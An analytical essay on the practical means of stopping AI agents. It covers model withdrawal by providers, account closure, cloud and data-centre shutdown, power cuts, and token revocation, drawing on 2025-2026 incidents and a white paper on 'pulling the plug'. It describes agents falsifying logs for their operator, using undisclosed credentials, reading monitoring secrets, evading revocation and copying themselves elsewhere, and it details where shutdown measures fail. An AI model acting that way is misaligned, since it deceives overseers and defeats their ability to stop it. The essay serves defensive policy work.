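Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said that the vulnerabilities the technique found were minor and already known, that nobody had shown it led to any harm, and that the government had given its evidence only verbally. Anthropic also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process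 that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has a stake in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also told Axios that the response was out of line with the research. She had read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. Nobody has published what the other five companies reported. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for withdrawing a model worldwide.

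Anthropic may still have been wrong to let the deadline pass. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks there was no jailbreak, but argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway because the White House needs to be able to demand this and deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency. I expect the same dispute over almost any urgent halt request, because damage may happen while a provider waits for proof, but a provider that complies first can be made to cut off its customers on very little evidence.

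The government let the models back in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 came back for users worldwide. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because its users were a short list of organisations that officials could check. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Perez points out that the rules proposed for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions under which a stopped system may start again.

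### Copies sold through other companies

Many customers bought Fable 5 from a company other than Anthropic. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business offered it through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic could presumably switch off access through Claude Platform on AWS by itself, but it had to ask Amazon to switch off access through Bedrock.

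At 9:26 p.m., 36 minutes after Anthropic's own notice, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the announcement in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. The State of AI reports that Microsoft's Foundry lost the model along with the others, and Anthropic later promised to re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which implies that all three had switched it off. The resold copies seem to have become unavailable the same evening, although the timing is less certain for Google than for Amazon. They stayed unavailable afterwards, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working again on Amazon's service on 1 July.

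The resellers had strong reasons to cooperate with a government order, and Amazon had raised the alarm itself. Closing one customer's account through a reseller could be slower. The reseller knows who the customer is, but the model company may not, so the two would have to compare records to be sure of cutting off the right one. What Anthropic can see is also changing. In September, AWS (2026) announced that Fable 5.1 would come with additional data retention, safety review and access policies wherever it was sold, but that some customers would be able to keep their data in a cloud environment they control.

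### What happened to agents in mid-task

When an agent's requests to the model return errors, what it does next depends on the program driving it. According to the web article *Suspending Fable 5 access*, sessions already using Fable 5 in Anthropic's own products ended with an error, while new sessions started on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Customers' own programs got an error whenever they asked for Fable 5.

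GitLab, which hosts software projects, had built Fable 5 into its agent service. Its incident record, *Duo* (2026), describes sustained high error rates after Anthropic withdrew the model. Users had to choose another model by hand, and GitLab ended the errors by removing Fable 5 from the menu. In ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer says a development workflow was "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at the job.

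These agents stopped, or at least paused until someone intervened. But programs often treat a missing model as a temporary fault. An unrelated bug had already caused provider errors with Fable 5 for users of the coding tool Cursor. The first user in the forum thread *Fable 5 Model Not Available* restarted and retried several times, wondering whether demand was too high. A program can also retry without a person. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes up to ten automatic retries for temporary failures, with growing pauses between them. Customers can also set up a chain of fallback models. According to the Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, which draws on the same documentation, Claude Code can move down the chain when its first model is unavailable.

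A fallback is sensible engineering for a company that depends on its agents, but it means that withdrawing the model may only make an agent less capable rather than stop it. How much this helps depends on the task. An attack that only the strongest models can carry out might fail on a weaker one, but the furniture shop's agent could use almost any model on the market to go on telling strangers that their orders are cancelled.

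A model can also be cut off in the middle of a response. Claude Code then keeps what the model has finished, runs any completed tool requests, and tries to continue from the results. It doesn't resend the whole request, because that could repeat an action. An agent may therefore take another action or two after losing access to its model. It may also leave a job half done, for example by paying a refund without recording it in the accounts. The published reports from June don't mention such damage, but GitLab and the others were describing coding agents and chat, where a half-finished job is usually easy to repair.

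The withdrawal hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, on hospitals, companies and researchers that suddenly lost Fable 5. As a way of stopping agents, the withdrawal was fast and nearly complete, but badly disproportionate.

### Closing accounts one at a time

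Anthropic had chosen to use the narrow form of revocation the year before, against a group of hackers. In November 2025 it reported that they had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

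Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far it went, closing accounts as it identified them. Some of the hackers' accounts therefore probably kept working for days after the first detection, and the attack had started some unknown time before that. Anthropic found the hackers in its own traffic, so no victim had to work out which model was involved. Closing the hackers' accounts presumably did little harm to anyone else.

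It is much less clear what kept the hackers from coming back. Anthropic improved its classifiers and its detection of this kind of attack, which might catch the same methods under a new account. Closing their accounts was unlikely to keep them out by itself. If Anthropic was right about who they were, they had evidently already got around its ban on access from China. They had also built their own software around Claude Code, mostly to run ordinary open-source hacking tools, and could presumably have used it with another company's model. Closing the accounts also did not cancel any passwords they had already stolen. Only the affected organisations, which Anthropic notified, could change those passwords.

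### When there is nobody to ask

An outsider can use provider-side revocation only after finding out which model drives the agent, and Hugging Face could not tell which model was attacking it. Even if the outsider guesses the right company, the company still has to find the account. A victim could send the provider the times of the attack and the names of the machines the agent touched, and the provider could search its records for them. This should work reasonably well for a model like Fable 5, with its 30 days of records, but hardly at all if the provider keeps no records.

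The provider then has to agree. Anthropic resisted the White House for hours when it had received only a request, and the bicycle shop's owner has far less influence. But the owner would be asking for much less. A provider loses very little by closing one account that is clearly doing harm, whereas Anthropic lost its newest product by withdrawing Fable 5. Timing also matters. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, when nobody's work depended on the model yet, although Perez recounts that it did so under protest.

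A government can enforce an order only against companies it has power over. The June directive affected customers everywhere because Anthropic is American. European politicians took it as a reason for Europe to build its own models. If Europe succeeds, there will be more providers that only governments other than the US can order to stop.

Open-weight models have no such provider. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the government took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people while anyone with enough computing power could still do what had alarmed it. The State of AI reports that another Chinese company, MiniMax, promptly advertised its own open-weight model as one that nobody can switch off centrally. To stop an agent that runs on such a model, an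 outsider has to disable its computer, revoke its credentials or cut its network connection. If the computer is a private machine, there may be no cloud company to contact.

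## Shutting an agent down at the cloud provider or the power supply

Some companies license closed models for customers to run on machines of their own choice, so a company may be unable to withdraw a model even when it is not open-weight. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) use such a licence in the main example of *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They examined whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity, and concluded that the authorities could not do so both quickly and legally.

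In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for "commercial cyber operations", which presumably means hacking for paying clients. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building that provides space, power and network connections for many companies' computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments from them disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds false logs to the firm, which operates the agent and helped build it, but has no reason to stop it because it seems to be working normally.

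Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard any law in their way. They are less likely to do so over a few hundred break-ins, so what the law lets them do, and how fast, matters more.

### The six-rung ladder

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the top.

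| Rung | Measure | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor what the agent is doing | Model company, operator |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Model company, cloud company |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Model company |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre company |
| 5 | Compel other companies to cut the network connections | Companies that carry internet traffic, colocation company |
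| 6 | Cut off the grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government |

Monitoring fails in the example because the firm relies on logs that the agent has falsified. Even with accurate logs, monitoring can miss a lot. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

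Only the firm relies on the false logs, though. A hospital keeps its own login records, and the colocation company can measure traffic on its own equipment. Outsiders may therefore know about the break-ins well before the operator does, as Hugging Face did in July.

Revoking the agent's credentials fails because it has used the firm's verified billing relationship to create more, and nobody has a complete list. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for this step called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, after which it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may well be true of the credentials the product manages, but it probably doesn't cover an account the agent opened elsewhere without telling anyone.

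The model company can't stop the agent because the licence gives it no operational control over the agent or the machines. In June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers' programs had to request each response from Anthropic or a reseller. Here the model's files are on machines that the firm leases, so the model company has no access to cut off. Ending the licence would put the firm legally in the wrong but wouldn't interrupt the agent.

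Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why measures short of a power cut might fail. The model company may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the agent may have compromised the systems that people would use to stop it, or people may take too long to agree that the situation is serious enough to act on. They argue that all four could easily occur together, because a capable agent would try to bring them about by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

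OpenAI's agents have already done some of this. They used credentials their operator didn't know about and read secrets belonging to its security monitoring. The example requires much more, because the agent has to keep up convincing false logs for weeks.

### How a cloud company shuts down a customer

The fourth rung is the first where someone can stop this agent without the firm's help or a list of its credentials. The colocation company can unplug a network cable or cut power to a rack of machines, but it usually can't log in to them. Whoever leases the machines to the firm may have more precise controls. A large cloud company normally has both kinds of control, and it takes several steps to shut an agent down at the cloud level.

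Before a cloud provider can shut an agent down, it has to find the right customer. A victim can usually supply the network address an attack came from and the time. The provider needs both because cloud companies reassign addresses, sometimes within minutes, and only their own records show who held one at a given moment. Even then, the address may lead to a bystander, such as the Modal customer whose machine OpenAI's agents took over in July.

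The cloud company then has to judge whether the complaint is true, normally without reading the customer's data, which it has promised to keep private. It can still see how many machines the customer rents, how much data it stores, how much traffic it sends and where that traffic goes. These records would show the agent in the example connecting to hundreds of hospitals and utilities. But a firm that tests other companies' security routinely makes similar connections, and if the cloud company asked about the traffic, the firm would check its logs and honestly reply that all was well.

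Suspending a customer's account stops them from ordering anything new, but it doesn't always stop machines that are already running, so the cloud company may have to stop those separately. Many customers also set up rules that automatically replace a failed machine. If staff stop a machine but leave the rule in place, a replacement may be running a few minutes later.

Temporary credentials can keep working after both steps. The cloud platform gives them to programs on its machines for using storage, databases and other services, and they often last for hours. Like the mail company's access tokens, they may work until they expire, so an agent that has copied one to a computer elsewhere can go on using it after its own machine is off. To prevent this, the cloud company has to make its services refuse every credential issued to the customer before a certain time. Anyone with a signed download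 link can also fetch the file, which in the example could be the model, until the link expires, so the company may need to replace the keys that sign those links.

The company also needs to preserve evidence. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the keys to whatever the agent has encrypted. Deleting a rented machine often deletes its disk too. Investigators therefore prefer to disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and disk, and then switch it off. This need not delay stopping the agent, because it can't reach anyone once the machine is disconnected. Preserving evidence matters more than usual when the operator's logs are false, because the copied disk and the cloud company's own traffic records may then be the best account of which organisations the agent got into.

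Finally, someone has to look for other copies. Cloud companies divide their machines into regions, and a list of a customer's machines in Virginia may not include the ones in Ireland. The customer's bills cover every region, so they are a useful check. A second account under another name is harder to find, and the company can't see a copy on a competitor's cloud. It can warn the competitor, which then has to repeat the process, starting with finding the customer.

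### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli intelligence unit, September 2025

In 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. People rather than an AI agent were running the system, but the case is still a good test of shutdown at the cloud provider, because the pressure to act came from outsiders and Microsoft had promised not to look at the customer's data.

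On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. As much as 8,000 terabytes was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The unit reportedly began storing calls there in 2022, according to Berger (2025), *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*.

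Microsoft had already investigated once, after employees and others raised concerns. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft (2025) warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own cloud, so these limits don't explain why the first review missed them.

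The second review began on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, and that the company had never opened the ministry's content. The reviewers found evidence supporting parts of the story, including evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services.

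Smith also thanked the Guardian, because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company's privacy commitments kept it from getting. A cloud company can tell from a storage bill that a customer keeps a huge amount of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consists of phone calls. An outsider who knows what the customer is doing can therefore help a lot with a cloud-level shutdown, if the company takes the outsider seriously. It is more likely to do that for a newspaper investigation than for a report that a small business submits through a web form.

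In late September, Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The announcement came 50 days after the Guardian's report and 41 days after the review began.

By then the unit had apparently moved the data. Sources cited by the Irish Examiner say the data left the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication, and that the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. According to Berger, Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had expected the cut-off, had backed up its data and had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft itself later said that the customer had ended up storing the data with another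 provider.

Microsoft may even have helped the ministry move its data. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using internal screenshots from whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports the group's allegations that the transfer started on 7 August, that Microsoft greatly raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at a time, and that it opened its review only after it had finished helping. Microsoft replied that the customer had chosen to move its own data and that the move "in no way impeded our investigation". The regulator was still assessing the complaint at the time.

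If the alleged dates are right, the unit could have moved 8,000 terabytes in about eight days, or nearly 12 gigabytes per second. Microsoft could have slowed this down without accusing anyone, by leaving the limits where they were until it had looked into the story. A temporary hold on large transfers seems a sensible first response to a serious complaint about a cloud customer, although it would be unfair to a customer who was leaving for innocent reasons.

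The cut-off was proportionate. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel, whereas closing every Israeli government account would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the surveillance. But the cut-off came too late to stop the surveillance, and the unit may have been able to carry on with another company. In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human-rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to the Hebrew news report *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026). Employees might now warn Microsoft sooner, but the customer could still leave before Microsoft acted.

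Berger sees the episode as proof that private companies, as well as governments, have kill switches, and he worries about how companies will use them. If companies often cut off security agencies, he argues, the agencies may stop relying on them. Ordinary customers could likewise protect themselves by keeping a second copy of everything with another cloud company. A hospital would be wise to do this anyway, but keeping a second copy also makes an agent harder to stop.

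### Cutting a building off from the internet

In the white paper's example, the colocation company may be unwilling to act, impossible to reach or itself compromised. It would have some reason to hesitate, since the firm is a verified customer whose own monitoring shows no problem. A court could order the company to shut the machines down, but Colgan and colleagues expect this to take time.

The fifth rung bypasses the colocation company. Traffic leaves a data centre through transit providers, which carry it to the rest of the internet, and through internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to each other directly. Each of these can refuse to carry traffic for the agent's addresses, but officials would have to reach all of them. A large colocation building attracts customers because many networks connect there, and if officials miss even one, the agent can stay online. According to the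 white paper, the legal powers for compelling all these companies are ill suited to the task, untested, or both.

Officials would also have to decide how much to block. If they block only the agent's known addresses, the agent may get new ones or send its traffic through a neighbour's machine, much as the agents in July looked for other routes when Hugging Face rejected them. Blocking the whole building would disconnect every other company in it.

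Even a complete network block leaves the agent running, and the agent could resume its work when someone restores the connection. The block also doesn't stop a copy elsewhere from using stolen credentials that the agent has already sent it. Its main advantage is that it keeps the agent from copying itself to outside machines while people decide what to do next.

### Cutting the electricity

Cutting the power is the last resort, and Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the machines may be hard to find or have backup power, or the law may be unclear.

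Officials may not know which building to cut off. Companies train leading models in a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but running a finished model takes far less computing power. An agent could therefore be running in many more places, which are smaller and less conspicuous. For example, a colocation data centre in a business park may look like a warehouse.

If officials do find the building, cutting its grid connection probably won't turn off the computers. Data centres have batteries that take over immediately and generators that start soon afterwards, usually with fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

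Suddenly disconnecting large data centres can seriously disrupt the grid. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia made 60 data centres disconnect at once, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. They switched to on-site backup power, according to *Personal Power Plants On Site Generation for Data Centers*, an article from the law firm Holland & Hart. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, an average of 25 megawatts per data centre, and its operators had to make emergency adjustments. The disconnection seems to have been a bigger problem for the grid than for the data centres. An official who cut off a very large data centre without preparation could therefore disrupt the grid while the agent kept running on backup power.

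The US government relies on data centres being able to run on backup generators. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Stopping an agent by cutting its power means shutting down the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. That normally requires getting the data centre company to cooperate or sending people into the building. But a cooperating company, or people inside the building, could turn off just the agent's machines and leave other customers running, so there is less need for a power cut in the cases where it is most likely to work.

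Some new data centres won't have a grid connection to cut. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites a report that Amazon is developing a gas-powered site in West Texas with 7.6 gigawatts of its own generating capacity. Microsoft is developing another site 30 miles away, of about 2 gigawatts, with the oil company Chevron. To cut the power at such a site, officials would have to go through the owner or perhaps its gas supplier.

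### The law on disconnecting a data centre

The legal obstacles arise because electricity law is meant to supply customers safely and keep the grid stable. Utilities can normally disconnect a customer for problems such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but a data centre running an agent may have neither. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026), a news article on the white paper, explains that the rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer program in one building that harms people thousands of miles away.

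Even the companies that run the grid have limited authority over data centres. In August 2026 PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a procedure to force data centres onto backup generators when electricity supplies run dangerously low. PJM said that it currently had no authority to curtail power to them, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages. A grid operator that can't cut off a data centre to prevent a blackout is unlikely to have the authority to do so over a hacking complaint.

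Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private companies don't act voluntarily. A judge could presumably address a shutdown order to the data centre company rather than the utility, which would avoid the problem of backup power. The judge would still need evidence that the agent was running in that building and causing the harm, and the firm could respond with weeks of clean logs.

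Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a fair criticism of any bill that lets officials order a shutdown without saying who must do what. An order to "cut the power" might have to go to a utility, a generator's owner and a data centre company, each of which would want to know whether it was liable for other customers' losses.

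Controls built into the chips might one day avoid some of these problems. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. Withholding the licence would stop a chip regardless of its power source. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Licensing would also not stop the ordinary chips already in use.

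### Agents that can move before the order arrives

Colgan and colleagues note a large exception to their analysis, which covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They say some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work". Heatmap makes the same point about court orders, which could take long enough for the agent to copy itself.

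Copying the files is unlikely to be an agent's main obstacle. A large model takes up roughly one terabyte. Copying it would take about a minute and a half at the speed implied by the complaint about Unit 8200, and less than three hours over a connection a hundred times slower. Some agents don't have to copy a model at all, because the program that drives them can call one over the internet from anywhere.

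Warning the agent makes this worse. Unit 8200 learned from a newspaper that it might lose its cloud account, seven weeks before it did. An agent with access to its operator's e-mail could get similar warning from lawyers' letters about a court case. Officials would do better to have the network connection cut first, without notice, and leave any dispute about cutting the electricity until afterwards.

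Finding somewhere to run is harder for the agent. A large model needs several expensive chips working together, and most of the machines an agent could break into don't have them, so it may have to rent them. That requires money and an account that a cloud company will accept. The agent in the white paper's example has both, through its victims' consulting fees and the firm's verified billing relationship.

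## Revoking a chat agent's stolen access across hundreds of companies, August 2025

An agent that moves to another machine still needs credentials to get into other people's accounts, and a company can revoke those credentials without knowing where the agent is running. In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to revoke an AI agent's credentials at short notice because thieves had stolen them. Stopping a misbehaving agent would have involved the same task of cancelling access they had given to another company's product.

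Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned and hosted it. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales records and support tickets. The connection used OAuth tokens, which Salesloft kept in Drift's cloud account.

### From the theft to the second round of revocation

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thieves had access to its GitHub account, where it kept code, from March to June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, reports that they stole data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for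 passwords and keys to other services.

The network company Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the attack on its Salesforce account to the second. The thieves got in on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how Cloudflare's support system worked and looked up how much data a program could request. On 17 August they copied the text of its support tickets in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

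Salesloft acted first, working with Salesforce on 20 August to revoke every access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. The revocation came twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so the thieves had probably finished with most of their victims, though it may have kept them from coming back.

Salesloft's first notice asked customers to log in again and reconnect Drift. In hindsight, this looks risky because reconnecting created a new token, presumably stored in the same place as the stolen ones. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the thieves may still have had some access to Drift when customers reconnected. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity.

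Many customers didn't yet know that the revocation concerned them. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that thieves had been in its account, and began its own wider round of revocations two days later.

Salesloft had also told customers that they were safe if they didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google found that this was wrong. The thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google disabled the connection and revoked the tokens eight days after the first mass revocation and nineteen days after the thieves used them.

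The same day, Salesforce disabled Drift's connections to its own products, including the workplace chat service Slack. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce cut off every other Salesloft product a few hours later. Drift itself kept running on customers' websites until 5 September, when Salesloft took it offline for eleven days.

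Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (The Hacker News, 2025), but fewer probably lost data. The 700 targets included Okta, which sells login and access-control software, and the stolen token did not work there (CyberScoop, *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*). The same article reports that nearly 40 companies had said publicly that they were caught up in the attack. This surely undercounts the victims, since many companies would rather not disclose an attack.

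### Who could revoke what

Each company could revoke only some of the access.

| Company | What it could cancel | What it had to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The OAuth tokens it managed centrally | API keys that customers had created in other companies' products |
| Salesforce | Any Salesloft product's connection to Salesforce accounts | Connections to Google and other services |
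| Google | Drift Email's access to Google Workspace | Connections to Salesforce and other services |
| Each customer | Its own Drift connections and API keys | Other customers' connections, and the storage the thieves had broken into |

Salesloft replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which it says invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers had to cancel their API keys themselves, one product at a time, because they had created them inside other companies' products. API keys, which model companies also use to identify their customers, often have no expiry date. Hunters' *Salesloft Drift OAuth Token Compromise Impacting Salesforce and Integrated Systems* reports that Drift could connect to nearly 60 outside platforms. If 700 customers had just three such keys each, they would have had to cancel 2,100 by hand.

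The stolen data contained further credentials, because people paste keys and passwords into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But it couldn't cancel keys to other companies' services that its customers had pasted in. Those customers had to do that themselves, and Cloudflare formally notified them on 2 September, sixteen days after the theft. The thieves were already trying out credentials on 9 August, when they tested a customer's Cloudflare token, possibly taken from an earlier victim, but it was invalid.

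A company could be exposed even after it stopped using the agent. The security company Zscaler dropped Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Thieves used the token to take customer contact details and the text of some support cases. Salesforce alerted Zscaler about a week after the thefts ended, and Zscaler revoked the token at once. Salesloft's mass revocation should already have disabled it by then, and Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that revoking it "didn't really matter by that point".

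Larsen and colleagues wrote that Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had notified the affected organisations. The software company Elastic received no notice but checked anyway because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce account was untouched but one e-mail account had been exposed through Drift Email. A customer that waited to be notified could easily have missed a similar exposure.

Salesforce's decision to cut off all of Salesloft's products was harder on bystanders. Salesloft's incident log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), dates the interruption from 28 August to 7 September. During those ten days, customers' sales activity didn't reach Salesforce, automatic updates failed, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Mandiant later found only limited scouting in the systems behind the other products, but Salesforce couldn't have known that on 28 August. The thieves had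 already spent months in Salesloft's code, and Google had just found a second set of stolen tokens. Cutting everything off for a few days seems defensible, but ten days is a long time for sales departments to work without current data.

The cut-off also didn't stop Salesloft's other AI agents. Salesloft told customers that its agents for researching accounts and personalising e-mails would keep using the data they had last copied from Salesforce. Revoking an agent's connection can therefore leave it writing to people on the basis of old records.

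### Limits that customers had set beforehand

Okta also used Drift, and the thieves had its token. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), they tried to use it on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the token only from a fixed range of internet addresses. Okta could do this because Salesloft had published the addresses that Drift used.

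This protection worked before anyone at Okta knew about the theft, and it didn't depend on Salesloft noticing anything. Few companies had set such limits. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting them is often slow manual work that needs help from every vendor, and Okta adds that many vendors don't offer them. The limits helped Okta again soon afterwards, when attackers began stealing tokens in late October from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the attackers could access the tokens of more than 200 organisations, and that Okta, also a Gainsight customer, was again unharmed.

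Okta also recommends tying tokens to the program that obtained them, using a standard called DPoP. The program uses a secret key to sign a fresh proof with every request. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the proof, so the service refuses their request.

Neither measure would stop an agent that misbehaves by itself, because it would connect from its usual address and sign with its own key. An attacker who could run commands inside Drift's cloud account might also have got past the address limits. Okta's description of the attack doesn't suggest that the thieves tried very hard. Bradbury described a short burst of attempts, and thought that a single script had probably gone through all the victims. That doesn't fit very well with the five days of careful preparation that Cloudflare recorded, but thieves with hundreds of tokens may have skipped the ones that failed.

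### Why a revoked token can keep working

Suppose a customer cancels a stolen refresh token at noon, just after the thief's program used it to get an access token that lasts 60 minutes. The service may check only the access token's signature and expiry time, in which case it will accept the token until one o'clock. At one call a second, the program can make up to 3,600 more calls. If the customer cancels at a random point in the access token's life, the average is 1,800.

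Cancelling the access token as well closes this gap if the service looks up each token before accepting it. A service that checks only signatures needs another way to detect the cancellation, such as a list of revoked tokens, which takes time to reach all its servers.

Sessions opened before the revocation can also stay active after it. Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, revoked its client secrets and removed Salesloft's software from its systems, partly to rule out leftover sessions. Larsen and colleagues advised Salesforce customers to set session timeouts for the same reason.

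Work that the program has already requested may continue too. The thieves who took Cloudflare's tickets asked Salesforce for a single bulk export, which Salesforce's own computers then carried out. Unless the platform cancels such jobs when it revokes the token, an export that has started may well finish.

Counting calls therefore understates the danger. An hour is long enough for 17 exports like the one at Cloudflare, and even a token that lasts five minutes allows one. Shorter-lived tokens are still worth having, but a cap on how much data one connection may export would have helped Cloudflare more.

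Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token at once, so this delay probably mattered little here. It would have added about an hour to the twelve days in which nobody had noticed the thefts.

### A worm built to delete files when cut off

Revocation can also do harm. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made packages of JavaScript code. *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (Berrueta, 2026) lists a report that the worm had infected more than 500 packages. A second version followed in November. The worm contained no AI model, but it used stolen credentials to spread, as an agent copying itself might.

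GitLab (2025) analysed the second version. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for credentials and published them in public GitHub repositories, where anyone could read them. If it found an npm token, it downloaded every package the programmer maintained, added itself to each and published them as new versions.

Removing an infected package from npm protects people who would have downloaded it later, but it doesn't clean the computers that already have it or the private stores where companies keep copies of packages they use. Any computer that is still infected can publish more infected packages.

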